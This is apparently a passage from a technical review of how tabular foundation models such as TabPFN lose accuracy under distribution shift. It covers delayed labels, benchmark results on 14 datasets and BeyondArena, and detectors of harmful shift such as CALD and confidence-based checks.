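When labels arrive late, forecasting becomes more valuable but less certain. The straight line through 100 labels has an error of 0.28 after the same delay, up from 0.041 but far below 1.21. This advantage lasts only while the trend continues. NOMADD has to forecast more periods ahead, although it chooses its settings by forecasting one period ahead. Its validation needs a gap as long as the label delay, or the chosen settings may extrapolate too aggressively. For Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a delay puts the queries further past the last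 date in the context.

The results of Lourenço and colleagues depend on immediate labels, since each row's label enters the memory right after the model predicts it. In many streams, neighbouring rows tend to share a label, which gives any method with the latest labels an advantage. If labels arrived 750 rows late, older rows would replace the entire short-term memory.

*StreamTab* gives an indirect estimate of how much delayed labels reduce performance. When Yang and Wu refreshed the context every 6,400 interactions instead of every 200, average precision fell by at most 1.9 points on the two datasets they examined most closely. But the features still included every new interaction. If labels were actually delayed, features that count past outcomes would also be out of date.

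When labels arrive late, retrieval can only choose from older rows, whose labels are more likely to be outdated. Standardising the features within each period needs no labels, so it can continue during the delay, but it corrects only for changes in the features' scale and meaning.

Late labels can also bias the context because some arrive sooner than others. A patient who returns on the third day has a label at once, while a patient who stays well has none until day 30. Among patients discharged last week, only those who came back have labels. A context that includes them will overstate the risk for current patients, so the hospital should leave out everyone discharged in the past 30 days, including those whose readmission it has already recorded.

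## How much accuracy real shifts cost

Bouadi and colleagues call confounding, covariate shift, temporal drift and spurious predictors the primary failure modes of in-context learners. This could mean that these problems greatly reduce the models' accuracy, or that they reduce it more than they would for a tree ensemble or neural network trained on the same rows. Either claim can be true without the other. If a shift lowers a foundation model's accuracy from 90% to 80% and a tree ensemble's from 85% to 78%, the foundation model has lost more but is still the better choice.

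### Losses on 14 datasets

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much accuracy TabPFN-2.5 loses under shift because they needed both harmful and harmless shifts to test a failure detector. For each dataset, they took the context from one population and compared accuracy on about 1,280 queries from that population with accuracy on about as many from another. Half the datasets are ordinary tables, and the rest are images or texts that a pretrained model had turned into columns of numbers.

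| Dataset | Context | Shifted queries | Accuracy without shift | Accuracy with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Men | Women | 82.0% | 91.4% |
| Diabetes (readmission) | Emergency admissions | Planned admissions | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Amazon (review texts) | Some reviewers | Other reviewers | 64.5% | 63.0% |
| Credit default | University education | Graduate school | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| Folktables (income) | One US state | Another state | 79.9% | 76.8% |
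| Bank marketing | May–August 2008 | October–November 2008 | 90.2% | 85.9% |
| CelebA (photographs) | Blond men, other women | Blond women, other men | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| CivilComments (texts) | No identity group mentioned | Identity group mentioned | 91.8% | 84.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | Three hospitals | Another hospital | 95.3% | 86.4% |
| Waterbirds (photographs) | Usual backgrounds | Unusual backgrounds | 98.8% | 87.1% |
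| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Original test images | Newly collected images | 79.5% | 67.0% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland | Hungary | 82.4% | 66.8% |
| PACS (images) | Photographs | Paintings, cartoons, sketches | 99.8% | 72.0% |
| Covertype (forest type) | 2,000–2,500 metres | Above 3,000 metres | 90.4% | 6.9% |

Accuracy fell by a median of 3.1 percentage points on the seven ordinary tables and 8.9 points on the images and texts. Some of the drop on images may come from the image model that produced the columns, since its inputs also change, for example to sketches or to a new hospital's staining.

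Covertype is an extreme case. Above 3,000 metres the forest consists of subalpine conifers, so a context drawn from lower elevations probably contains few or no examples of the correct labels. Any model that learned only from those rows would predict poorly there.

Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points. This threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious bound on how far chance alone could move the result:

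threshold = √( ln(1 / 0.05) / 1280 ) = 0.048

By this rule, seven shifts were harmful, but only two of them were in ordinary tables. But the threshold depends on the number of queries, not on how much an error matters. With 2,000 queries, it would be 3.9 points, and bank marketing and CelebA would also count as harmful. The study labels the CelebA shift benign, although the error rate almost doubled, from 4.8% to 9.2%.

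### Harder queries or the wrong context

Two of the shifts raised accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues explain how this can happen with an exact formula for a fixed context and model:

loss of accuracy = E[ (r(x, y) − 1) · mistake(x, y) ]

The average is over the context's population. Here r is a case's frequency among the queries divided by its frequency in that population, and "mistake" is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise, so cases the model gets right add nothing to the average, however much their frequency changes. The formula holds only if every case among the queries could also have occurred in the context's population.

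Suppose a fifth of patients have several illnesses, and a model is wrong about 30% of them and 5% of the others. Its overall error rate is 10%. If the share of patients with several illnesses doubles, the overall error rate rises to 15%, and if that share halves, the rate drops to 7.5%, even though the model is as accurate as before within each group.

The rise on the Adult data also calls for caution, because TabPFN's higher accuracy on women mostly reflects an easier task. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had a high income, so predicting "low" for everyone would be right for about 70% of the men and 89% of the women. TabPFN beat that baseline by about 12 percentage points for men but only about 2 for women.

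A before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the difficulty of the queries with the accuracy lost by using the wrong context. Keeping the queries fixed and changing only the context isolates that loss. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports results that allow this comparison for three US states. The table regroups TabPFN's mean scores by the state that supplied the queries.

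| Queries | Context from the same state | Context from another state |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 83.0 | 78.0 (Arizona) |
| Michigan | 77.7 | 79.7 (Massachusetts) |
| Arizona | 78.2 | 76.8 (Michigan) |

With context rows from Arizona, TabPFN scored almost the same in Arizona (78.2) and Massachusetts (78.0), but it would have scored 83.0 in Massachusetts with local rows, so the Arizona context lowered its score there by 5 points. With the Massachusetts context, its score fell from 83.0 in Massachusetts to 79.7 in Michigan, yet that was still 2 points higher than with Michigan's own rows. Averaged over the three states, using another state's context lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

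Some subgroups are also affected more than the average suggests. In Massachusetts, the score for the worst-served group was 77.0 with local context and 61.6 with context from Arizona. In Michigan, the worst-served group's score rose from 63.5 with local context to 71.9 with context from Massachusetts. Three states are too few for a general estimate, but they show that the usual comparison can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

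### Nine foundation models on TableShift

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, a July 2026 study by Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, covers more models but fewer datasets. It tested nine foundation models, including four versions of TabPFN, on three datasets from the TableShift benchmark:

- HELOC: will a borrower repay a home equity credit line? The study describes the shift as a change in label frequencies.
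- Childhood Lead: does a child have a high level of lead in the blood? Context and queries differ in household poverty.
- Voting: will a person vote in a US presidential election? The context comes from outside the South and the queries from the South.

Without a shift, AUROC was 0.70 to 0.74 on HELOC, and 0.88 to 0.90 on Voting for all the models tested there except Mitra, which scored lower. Under shift, the typical score across all datasets was about 0.77 to 0.78. The reported drop ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the shift, and was largest on Childhood Lead and smallest on Voting. According to the text, every model did worse on every dataset, but the paper's summary by type of pretraining includes a few small improvements.

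Several of these differences are close in size to the sampling error. The unshifted HELOC test has only 278 rows. Even with balanced classes, an AUROC of 0.72 on that many rows has a standard error of about 0.03, half the largest loss in the study.

The term "label shift" is also doubtful for HELOC, because a pure label shift leaves AUROC unchanged. If the drop is real, the borrowers within each class must have changed too. Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, who introduced the benchmark in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), acknowledge there that they use such terms loosely.

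Models that did better without a shift generally did better with one, as Gardner and colleagues had found for conventional models. Loza and colleagues conclude that foundation models have no inherent advantage in robustness. Their comparison of models pretrained on real and synthetic data is hard to use because they class TabFM, a Google model, as pretrained on real data but elsewhere describe its training data as synthetic. They did not test tree ensembles, so we can't tell from their results whether foundation models lose more accuracy than trees do.

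### Foundation models against trained models

The broadest comparison with conventional methods is BeyondArena, a benchmark that Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues introduced in *Beyond IID* (June 2026). They examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, which have between 100 and a million training rows. The 11 models are three foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT), five tree ensembles, two neural networks and a linear model.

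The right split for a dataset depends on its use. A random split is appropriate for finding fraud among past transactions, but stopping fraud as it happens requires a temporal split, where the test rows are later than the training rows. A grouped split keeps all the rows from one hospital, country or customer together, so every query comes from a group that the context lacks. When Purucker and colleagues replaced the grouped split with a random one on two datasets, the order of the models changed substantially, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60 between the old and new orders.

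The main results are Elo scores, a system from chess. Every pair of models plays a match on each split, and the one with the lower error wins. The difference between two scores gives the expected share of wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time, and a default version of XGBoost always has a score of 1,000. A narrow win counts as much as a large one, and if a shift lowered every model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, no Elo score would change. Elo scores can therefore show which model is best on shifted data, but not how much accuracy the models lost because of the shift. A model with a low score on grouped data did not necessarily lose more accuracy than the others, since it might also have ranked low on a random split of the same tables.

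Foundation models did best on small tables and random splits. They stayed competitive on temporal data with up to 100,000 rows, but on grouped data they fell behind trees and neural networks that Purucker and colleagues had tuned and ensembled. Across all 142 datasets, at least one foundation model significantly beat every conventional model on half and matched the best conventional model on another 20%. Foundation models clearly lost on 42 datasets.

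Dataset size accounts for much of in-context learners' apparent weakness under drift. Of the temporal datasets, 57% have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the other datasets. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on tables that large, so the benchmark substituted the score of a default random forest. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 did run on them, but were also far behind.

To separate these factors, Purucker and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the rank of the best foundation model from a dataset's size, split and column types. The only significant predictors were having more than 100,000 rows and having a grouped split. A temporal split was not significant, but the regression could easily miss a moderate effect of drift, because the percentages above imply that only nine or ten temporal datasets have 100,000 rows or fewer.

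### Why unseen groups are difficult

Rows from the same hospital resemble one another, so a grouped table contains less information than its length suggests. Take 1,000 patients from 10 hospitals of equal size, and suppose the outcomes of two patients from the same hospital have a correlation of 0.05. For estimating the average outcome across hospitals, these rows are worth only about

1000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 168

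independent patients. A model that cannot see which rows belong together may treat a pattern from these 10 hospitals as if 1,000 separate patients supported it.

Purucker and colleagues chose settings for the conventional models in BeyondArena by testing them on groups held out from the training data, which favours settings that carry over to new groups. The foundation models had no such step and received all the training rows as context. The benchmark also removed the column that identifies the group from tables where rows in one group can have different labels. Purucker and colleagues found that TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially on such tables without this preprocessing, and concluded that the benchmark underrates it.

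Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, is one of the institutions behind BeyondArena. Two of the benchmark's authors also worked on TabPFN-2.6 and TabPFN-3, while others worked on the competing models RealMLP and TabICLv2. The results on grouped data were unfavourable to TabPFN, so a bias towards it can hardly explain them.

### TabPFN-3.5 on the same benchmark

Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5 in September 2026, three months after BeyondArena appeared. Its pretraining includes tasks with queries from unseen groups. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on BeyondArena overall, but tuned ensembles of neural networks still had the highest Elo on grouped, temporal and large datasets. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best baselines for grouped and temporal data.

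On grouped tables where labels vary within a group, Prior Labs gave the TabPFN models the group identifier that BeyondArena normally removes. The next table shows how this changed the Elo scores on grouped data with up to 100,000 rows.

| Model | Without the identifier | With the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 1139 | 1176 |
| TabFM | 1167 | 1187 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1240 | 1288 |

The identifier raised TabPFN-3.5 by 48 Elo points, from sixth place to first. A gain of that size corresponds to winning 57% of matches instead of half, so the leading models must be close together. Moving from TabPFN-3 to TabPFN-3.5 added about 100 points with or without the identifier, so most of the progress came from the new model.

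Real users usually know which hospital a record comes from, so including the identifier is reasonable. Prior Labs also gave the other models the identifier, and only TabFM improved, but it tested only the default versions, so the tuned ensembles at the top of the ranking might have improved too. With large tables included, TabPFN-3.5 came fourth on grouped data with the identifier and ninth without it.

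### Whether in-context learners lose more

The older comparisons give mixed results. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared TabPFN-v2 with XGBoost on nine datasets from TableShift and the similar WhyShift benchmark. XGBoost was more accurate under both concept shift and covariate shift, with a smaller lead under covariate shift. XGBoost may also have been more accurate without a shift, so these results don't establish that TabPFN-v2 lost more accuracy. The datasets had up to 50,000 rows, but TabPFN-v2 supports only 10,000.

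*TabFSBench* (2025) tested how models perform when columns become unavailable in the queries. On two-class problems with all columns intact, XGBoost ranked third of 24 models, LightGBM fifth and TabPFN seventh. At the most severe setting, XGBoost was last and LightGBM second to last, while TabPFN was ninth. CatBoost fell only from second to eighth, so not all tree ensembles dropped as sharply.

In the side-by-side tests covered earlier, TabPFN lost as much accuracy as a random forest on the biased Adult sample and less than tree ensembles on data streams. Other foundation models lost more than trees on the gut bacteria data.

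The evidence does not show that in-context learners generally lose more accuracy to shift than trained models do. Their best-documented disadvantage was on grouped data, and TabPFN-3.5 appears to have closed most of that gap for tables with up to 100,000 rows. The word "primary" is also hard to defend, because in BeyondArena having too many rows was as clear a sign of poor performance as having unseen groups, and row count has nothing to do with a difference between context and queries.

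### What a natural split mixes together

Most of these results come from splitting real data by one variable, such as year, hospital or state, so everything correlated with that variable changes too.

The 4-point loss on the bank marketing data is the combined effect of the changes between the context, which ends in August 2008, and the queries, which begin in October. Lehman Brothers collapsed in between, and the interest rate and consumer confidence columns changed abruptly, which is covariate shift. Customers with the same recorded details may also have become more or less willing to accept an offer, which is concept shift, and the share who accepted may have changed too.

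The heart disease data have a similar problem, because Hungarian patients differ from those in Cleveland and the two hospitals also measured some things differently. A lower score could come from the change in patients, the change in measurement, or both.

A grouped split often selects its test groups at random from the same collection as the training groups. Averaged over many such splits, the features and labels have the same distribution in the training and test data, but the model cannot learn about the query's own hospital or customer from other rows. A temporal split can also contain new customers, and a grouped split can contain both old and recent rows, so the type of split alone is not enough to distinguish drift from differences between groups.

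Waterbirds and CelebA come closest to isolating one cause of lost accuracy. In this version of Waterbirds, every context image has the usual background and every query image has the unusual one. A model that relied entirely on the background would get every query wrong, so TabPFN, which got 87.1% right, must have relied mostly on the birds. But these splits are artificial, because real data would rarely contain only typical cases.

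For an ordinary table, separating the causes of lost accuracy requires labelled rows from the new population and several contexts for the same queries. With the heart data, one could first replace the Cleveland rows with Hungarian ones to find the total accuracy lost to the wrong context. Resampling the Cleveland patients to match the Hungarian ages would then show how much of that loss comes from age. Converting a measurement to the Hungarian convention would do the same for that column.

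## Detecting a harmful shift and telling which kind it is

A hospital knows the age, ward and length of stay of the patients it discharged this week, but it will not know for a month which of them come back. If a shift has made its predictions worse, it would like to find out sooner. It can use the new patients' records to check whether the inputs have changed, but not whether the labels still follow the old rule.

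### Two worlds with the same inputs

In the earlier hospital example, 80% of ward B patients and 20% of ward A patients return. Half the context comes from each ward, so a PFN predicts that ward B patients will return and ward A patients will not. Then someone swaps the two ward codes in the database.

| | Codes unchanged | Codes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries recorded as ward B | 50% | 50% |
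| Return rate for recorded ward B | 80% | 20% |
| Return rate for recorded ward A | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the model | 80% | 20% |

A detector without query labels uses only the context and the query inputs, which have the same distribution in both columns of the table, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. If it raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, it also detects the swap 5% of the time. More queries would not help, and neither would the network's internal representations, because the network computes them from the same inputs.

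*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this. For an arbitrary classifier, old labelled data and new inputs determine the new accuracy only if they also determine the new P(Y | X), which requires an assumption about the shift. Assuming either covariate shift (if the old data cover the new inputs) or label shift is enough, but the inputs may fit both assumptions equally well.

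Suppose the share of queries from ward B rises from 50% to 68%. This could be a covariate shift, with the return rate within each ward unchanged. It could also be a label shift. In the old data, ward B held 80% of the patients who returned and 20% of those who did not, so under a label shift, a share of 68% would mean that 80% of patients now return.

| Return rate | If covariate shift | If label shift |
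|---|---|---|
| Ward B | 80% | 94% |
| Ward A | 20% | 50% |
| All patients | 61% | 80% |

Someone who assumed label shift and applied the prior-ratio correction would get the right-hand column. If the shift was a covariate shift, the correction would replace a correct 20% for ward A with a wrong 50%.

Spurious predictors cause a similar problem. If two columns agree in every context row and disagree in many queries, the disagreement is easy to notice, but only labels can show which column to follow. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric example in which no amount of unlabelled data can show whether a classifier should use a point's horizontal or vertical position.

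### How many fresh labels are enough

A few dozen labels can often answer a specific question, such as whether a shift is covariate shift or label shift. In the example with 68% of queries from ward B, out of 30 newly labelled patients from ward A, about 6 should return under covariate shift and about 15 under label shift. If we choose label shift when more than 10 return and covariate shift otherwise, we will be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case.

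Drift can be detected in a similar way. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether home visits have cut ward B's return rate from 80% to 60%. It could follow 50 recent ward B patients and conclude that the rate has fallen if 34 or fewer return. This test would raise a false alarm 3% of the time and detect the drop 90% of the time.

Guarantees for every class need more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. Within each class, the set should contain the true label at least a fraction 1 − α of the time. A set containing every label always meets this target but is useless. The paper proves that old labels and unlimited new unlabeled inputs can't in general determine how large the sets need to be. A method that meets the target for every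 distribution compatible with the data must return needlessly large sets for some of them.

Their remedy is to label some new cases. With K classes and confidence 1 − δ, their method needs at least

log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α)

fresh labels from each class before it can ever leave that class out of a set. For two classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, that is 42 labels per class. If only one case in ten is positive, the hospital would have to label about 420 random cases to get 42 positives.

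### Changed inputs and falling confidence

Changes in the inputs are much easier to detect. One standard test trains a classifier to tell old rows from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out rows, the two populations differ. But the test also detects harmless changes, including changes among the cases the model gets right.

The model's confidence is more closely related to its errors. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which uses it to estimate accuracy on new queries. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new queries below the threshold is then the estimated error rate. If a model is wrong on 10% of old cases, and 10% of all old cases have a confidence below 0.65, the threshold is 0.65. If 18% of new queries fall below 0.65, the estimated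 accuracy is 82%.

Garg and colleagues found these estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on image and text classifiers. But the method depends on confidence falling when errors rise. Swapping the ward codes would leave the model's confidence unchanged, so the estimate would stay the same while accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

### How CALD works

Nguyen and colleagues built Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), a detector for PFNs. It tests a batch of queries by briefly tuning the decoder, the small final part of the network that turns each row's representation into class probabilities.

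1. Set aside 128 labelled rows, called anchors, from the same population as the context.
2. Take a batch of 128 unlabelled queries and record the class that the PFN predicts for each.
3. Tune the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchors' labels correctly while moving away from its own recorded predictions for the queries.
4. Record the final loss on the anchors and restore the original decoder.
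5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with K batches known to come from the old population. This gives K reference losses, which the user collects before deployment.
6. Raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is unusually low, meaning below the lowest 5% or so of the reference losses.

With q for the model's probabilities and C for the number of classes, the losses are

anchor loss = average over anchors of −log q(y | x)

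disagreement loss = average over queries of (1 / (C − 1)) · Σ −log q(c | x)

total loss = anchor loss + β · disagreement loss

The sum covers every class c except the one the PFN first predicted, and β is normally 1. With two classes, the disagreement loss is the negative log-probability of the other class. The loss for a query is 3.0 if the model assigns its original prediction a probability of 95%, and 0.9 if it assigns 60%.

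A low anchor loss triggers the alarm because it means the decoder can reverse its predictions for the queries and still fit the anchors. This is possible when the queries' representations differ from those of the anchors. Ordinary queries have representations similar to the anchors', so a change to the decoder that reverses its predictions for them also damages its predictions for the anchors, and the anchor loss stays high.

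The same argument can be put in terms of gradients. Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss, g_e the gradient of the disagreement loss and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One step changes the anchor loss by approximately

−η · (‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e)

If ‖g_a‖² is 1 and g_a · g_e is −0.8 for an ordinary batch and 0 for a shifted one, the anchor loss falls five times as fast with the shifted batch. When β is 0, the queries do not influence the tuning, and CALD's ability to separate shifted from ordinary batches dropped to exactly chance on all five datasets tested.

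### What the theory guarantees

If a new batch comes from the old population, its anchor loss is equally likely to take any rank among the K reference losses and itself. Nguyen and colleagues use this to bound the false-alarm rate:

P(false alarm) ≤ α + 1/(K + 1)

Here α is the share of reference losses below the alarm threshold. With K = 99 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.06. It applies to each batch separately, so a hospital that tests one batch a day could get up to 22 false alarms a year.

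The bound requires the user to fix all the settings in advance. It therefore does not cover the main results of Nguyen and colleagues, who chose a learning rate for each dataset and model using batches they knew were shifted. They also tested a fixed learning rate of 0.001. With 50 reference batches, the measured false-alarm rate averaged between 0.064 and 0.068 under four sets of conditions, below the bound of 0.07.

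A second theorem addresses whether CALD detects real shifts. It says that the expected anchor loss is lower for shifted batches if

ε < γ / B

where ε is the largest cosine similarity between the representations of anchors and shifted queries, γ measures how strongly ordinary queries interfere with fitting the anchors, and B limits the size of the quantities involved. The condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it. The estimates of ε were about 0.5 or higher, while γ / B never exceeded 0.01.

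They attribute the failure to the theorem's worst-case constants, but those can't fully explain it. On eight of the ten benchmarks, the estimate of γ was negative, so the interference that the theorem assumes for ordinary queries was missing at the start of tuning. Over all 50 steps, however, ordinary queries interfered more than shifted ones on nine of the ten benchmarks. The mechanism therefore seems real, but the theorem does not show when it will work.

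### Detection on 14 datasets

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other detectors on the 14 datasets whose accuracy losses appear in the previous section. Each detector used a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate when there is no shift. The table shows the average results over the seven harmful and the seven benign shifts.

| Detector | Alarm rate on harmful shifts | Silence rate on benign shifts |
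|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% |
| Classifier that separates old from new rows | 89% | 9% |

GradOrth measures how much of a query's representation lies along the main directions of the old data. CALD with TabICL had the best combination of the two rates, but monitoring the model's highest class probability detected harmful shifts just as well. With TabPFN, CALD detected only 19% of the shifted batches from Camelyon17 and 46% of those from Waterbirds.

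Both versions of CALD raised an alarm on almost every shifted batch from the bank marketing and diabetes data. The bank shift only narrowly counts as benign.

CALD raised no alarms on the Adult data, but this result is also less impressive than it looks, because CALD raises an alarm only when the anchor loss is low. The shifted batches had higher anchor losses than the ordinary batches, with no overlap. The theory does not explain why a harmless shift should raise the loss.

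Fixing the learning rate at 0.001 barely changed how well CALD separated the two kinds of batch on average, but it changed some individual results a lot. AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.769 for TabICL on CIFAR-10 and rose from 0.675 to 0.999 for TabPFN on Camelyon17.

To reduce false alarms, Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a second condition, a drop in confidence. They measured the drop as the model's average probability for the correct labels of old rows minus its average highest probability on the new queries. They tested this with TabPFN, the fixed learning rate and a second version of Camelyon17.

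| Condition for an alarm | Alarm rate on harmful shifts | Silence rate on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD | 80% | 50% |
| Drop in confidence | 97% | 76% |
| Both | 77% | 83% |

The drop in confidence alone did better than CALD on both measures, without any tuning of the decoder. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that combining the two is silent more often than CALD alone, but compared with confidence alone, the combination was silent 7 points more often and lost 20 points of detection. CALD is also slow, taking 8.4 seconds per batch for TabPFN on an H100 graphics processor, while the 15 other detectors each took less than a second. There is therefore little reason to choose CALD over a simple confidence check on these datasets, although the confidence check would fail if the model stayed overconfident on shifted queries.

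Nguyen and colleagues showed the two-worlds problem in practice by permuting the labels while leaving the query inputs alone, which cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of ten datasets, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift. The exception was Covertype, where the sampling had also slightly changed the inputs. When they changed the class frequencies instead, the AUROC was at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. CALD missed the change on the bank marketing and diabetes data, where the classes have such similar features that changing their proportions hardly alters the inputs.

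### The geometry of TabPFN's representations

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, looked for signs of unreliability inside TabPFN-v2. At each of the network's 12 layers, they linked each query's representation to its four nearest neighbours. They then counted the separate clusters and loops that formed and disappeared from layer to layer. They hypothesised that an easy task produces a few stable clusters and a difficult one produces many short-lived fragments.

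The data were synthetic, so the true probability of each label was known and could be compared with TabPFN's probabilities. In the most detailed test, the points lay on a warped circle, and nine difficulty levels added noise, distortion and irrelevant features. The average gap between TabPFN's probability for its predicted class and the true one rose from 0.022 on the three easiest levels to 0.244 on the three hardest. The number of fragments had a rank correlation of 0.92 with this gap.

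This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the number of fragments also correlated at 0.94 with the difficulty level. Any quantity that rises steadily with noise would track the error in such a test. Across six shapes, the correlation with the gap was only 0.51. For points on a trefoil knot, the relation reversed, and representations became simpler as prediction errors increased.

Batch size also matters. With 300 queries, the total persistence of long-lived loops rose with difficulty, but with 5,000 it fell, so a user would need reference values from batches of the same size.

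Hu and Ghelichi suggest monitoring these measures for population drift, but they did not test a shift between context and queries. The measures may help identify difficult tables. It is unknown whether using them alongside confidence gives a better warning of shift than confidence alone.

### From an alarm to a remedy

An alarm from any of these detectors does not identify the cause. Fresh labels can show that P(Y | X) has changed, but not why. If half the patients on each of a new hospital's two wards return, the hospital may assign beds differently from the old one, or the care on each ward may be different.

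Dates and environment labels, which record the site or batch each row came from, help identify the kind of shift. If recent patients at the old hospital still return at the old rates, the cause is a difference between the hospitals rather than the passage of time. To find out whether the ward itself affects patients, someone has to intervene, for example by assigning beds at random and comparing return rates.

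The table lists the evidence to look for in each case and the remedy that it supports.

| Failure | Observable sign | Data needed to confirm it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with similar labelled rows available | The mix of query inputs differs from the context | Query inputs, plus some fresh labels to check that P(Y \| X) is unchanged | Choose context rows that resemble the queries |
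| Covariate shift beyond the labelled data | Queries lie far from every labelled row | Query inputs | Withhold predictions until there are labels for some of the new cases, then add these to the context |
| Label shift | The predicted class frequencies change | Fresh labels, to count the classes and check that the profile of each class is unchanged | Apply the prior-ratio correction |
| Confounding that differs between sites | Accuracy differs between sites, possibly with no change in the inputs | Environment labels and fresh labels from each site | Draw context rows evenly from several sites, or use S-swap if the affected column is known not to be a cause |
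| Confounding when someone plans to act on a feature | None in the query inputs | An intervention, ideally a randomised trial | Base the decision on the estimated effect of the action, not on the ordinary prediction |
| Spurious predictor | Columns that agreed in the context disagree in the queries | Fresh labels for the cases where they disagree, or labelled rows from several environments | Remove the unstable column or mix environments in the context |
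| Temporal drift | Errors increase as the labelled rows get older | Fresh labels with dates | Replace old rows with recent ones, or forecast the change if it follows a steady trend |
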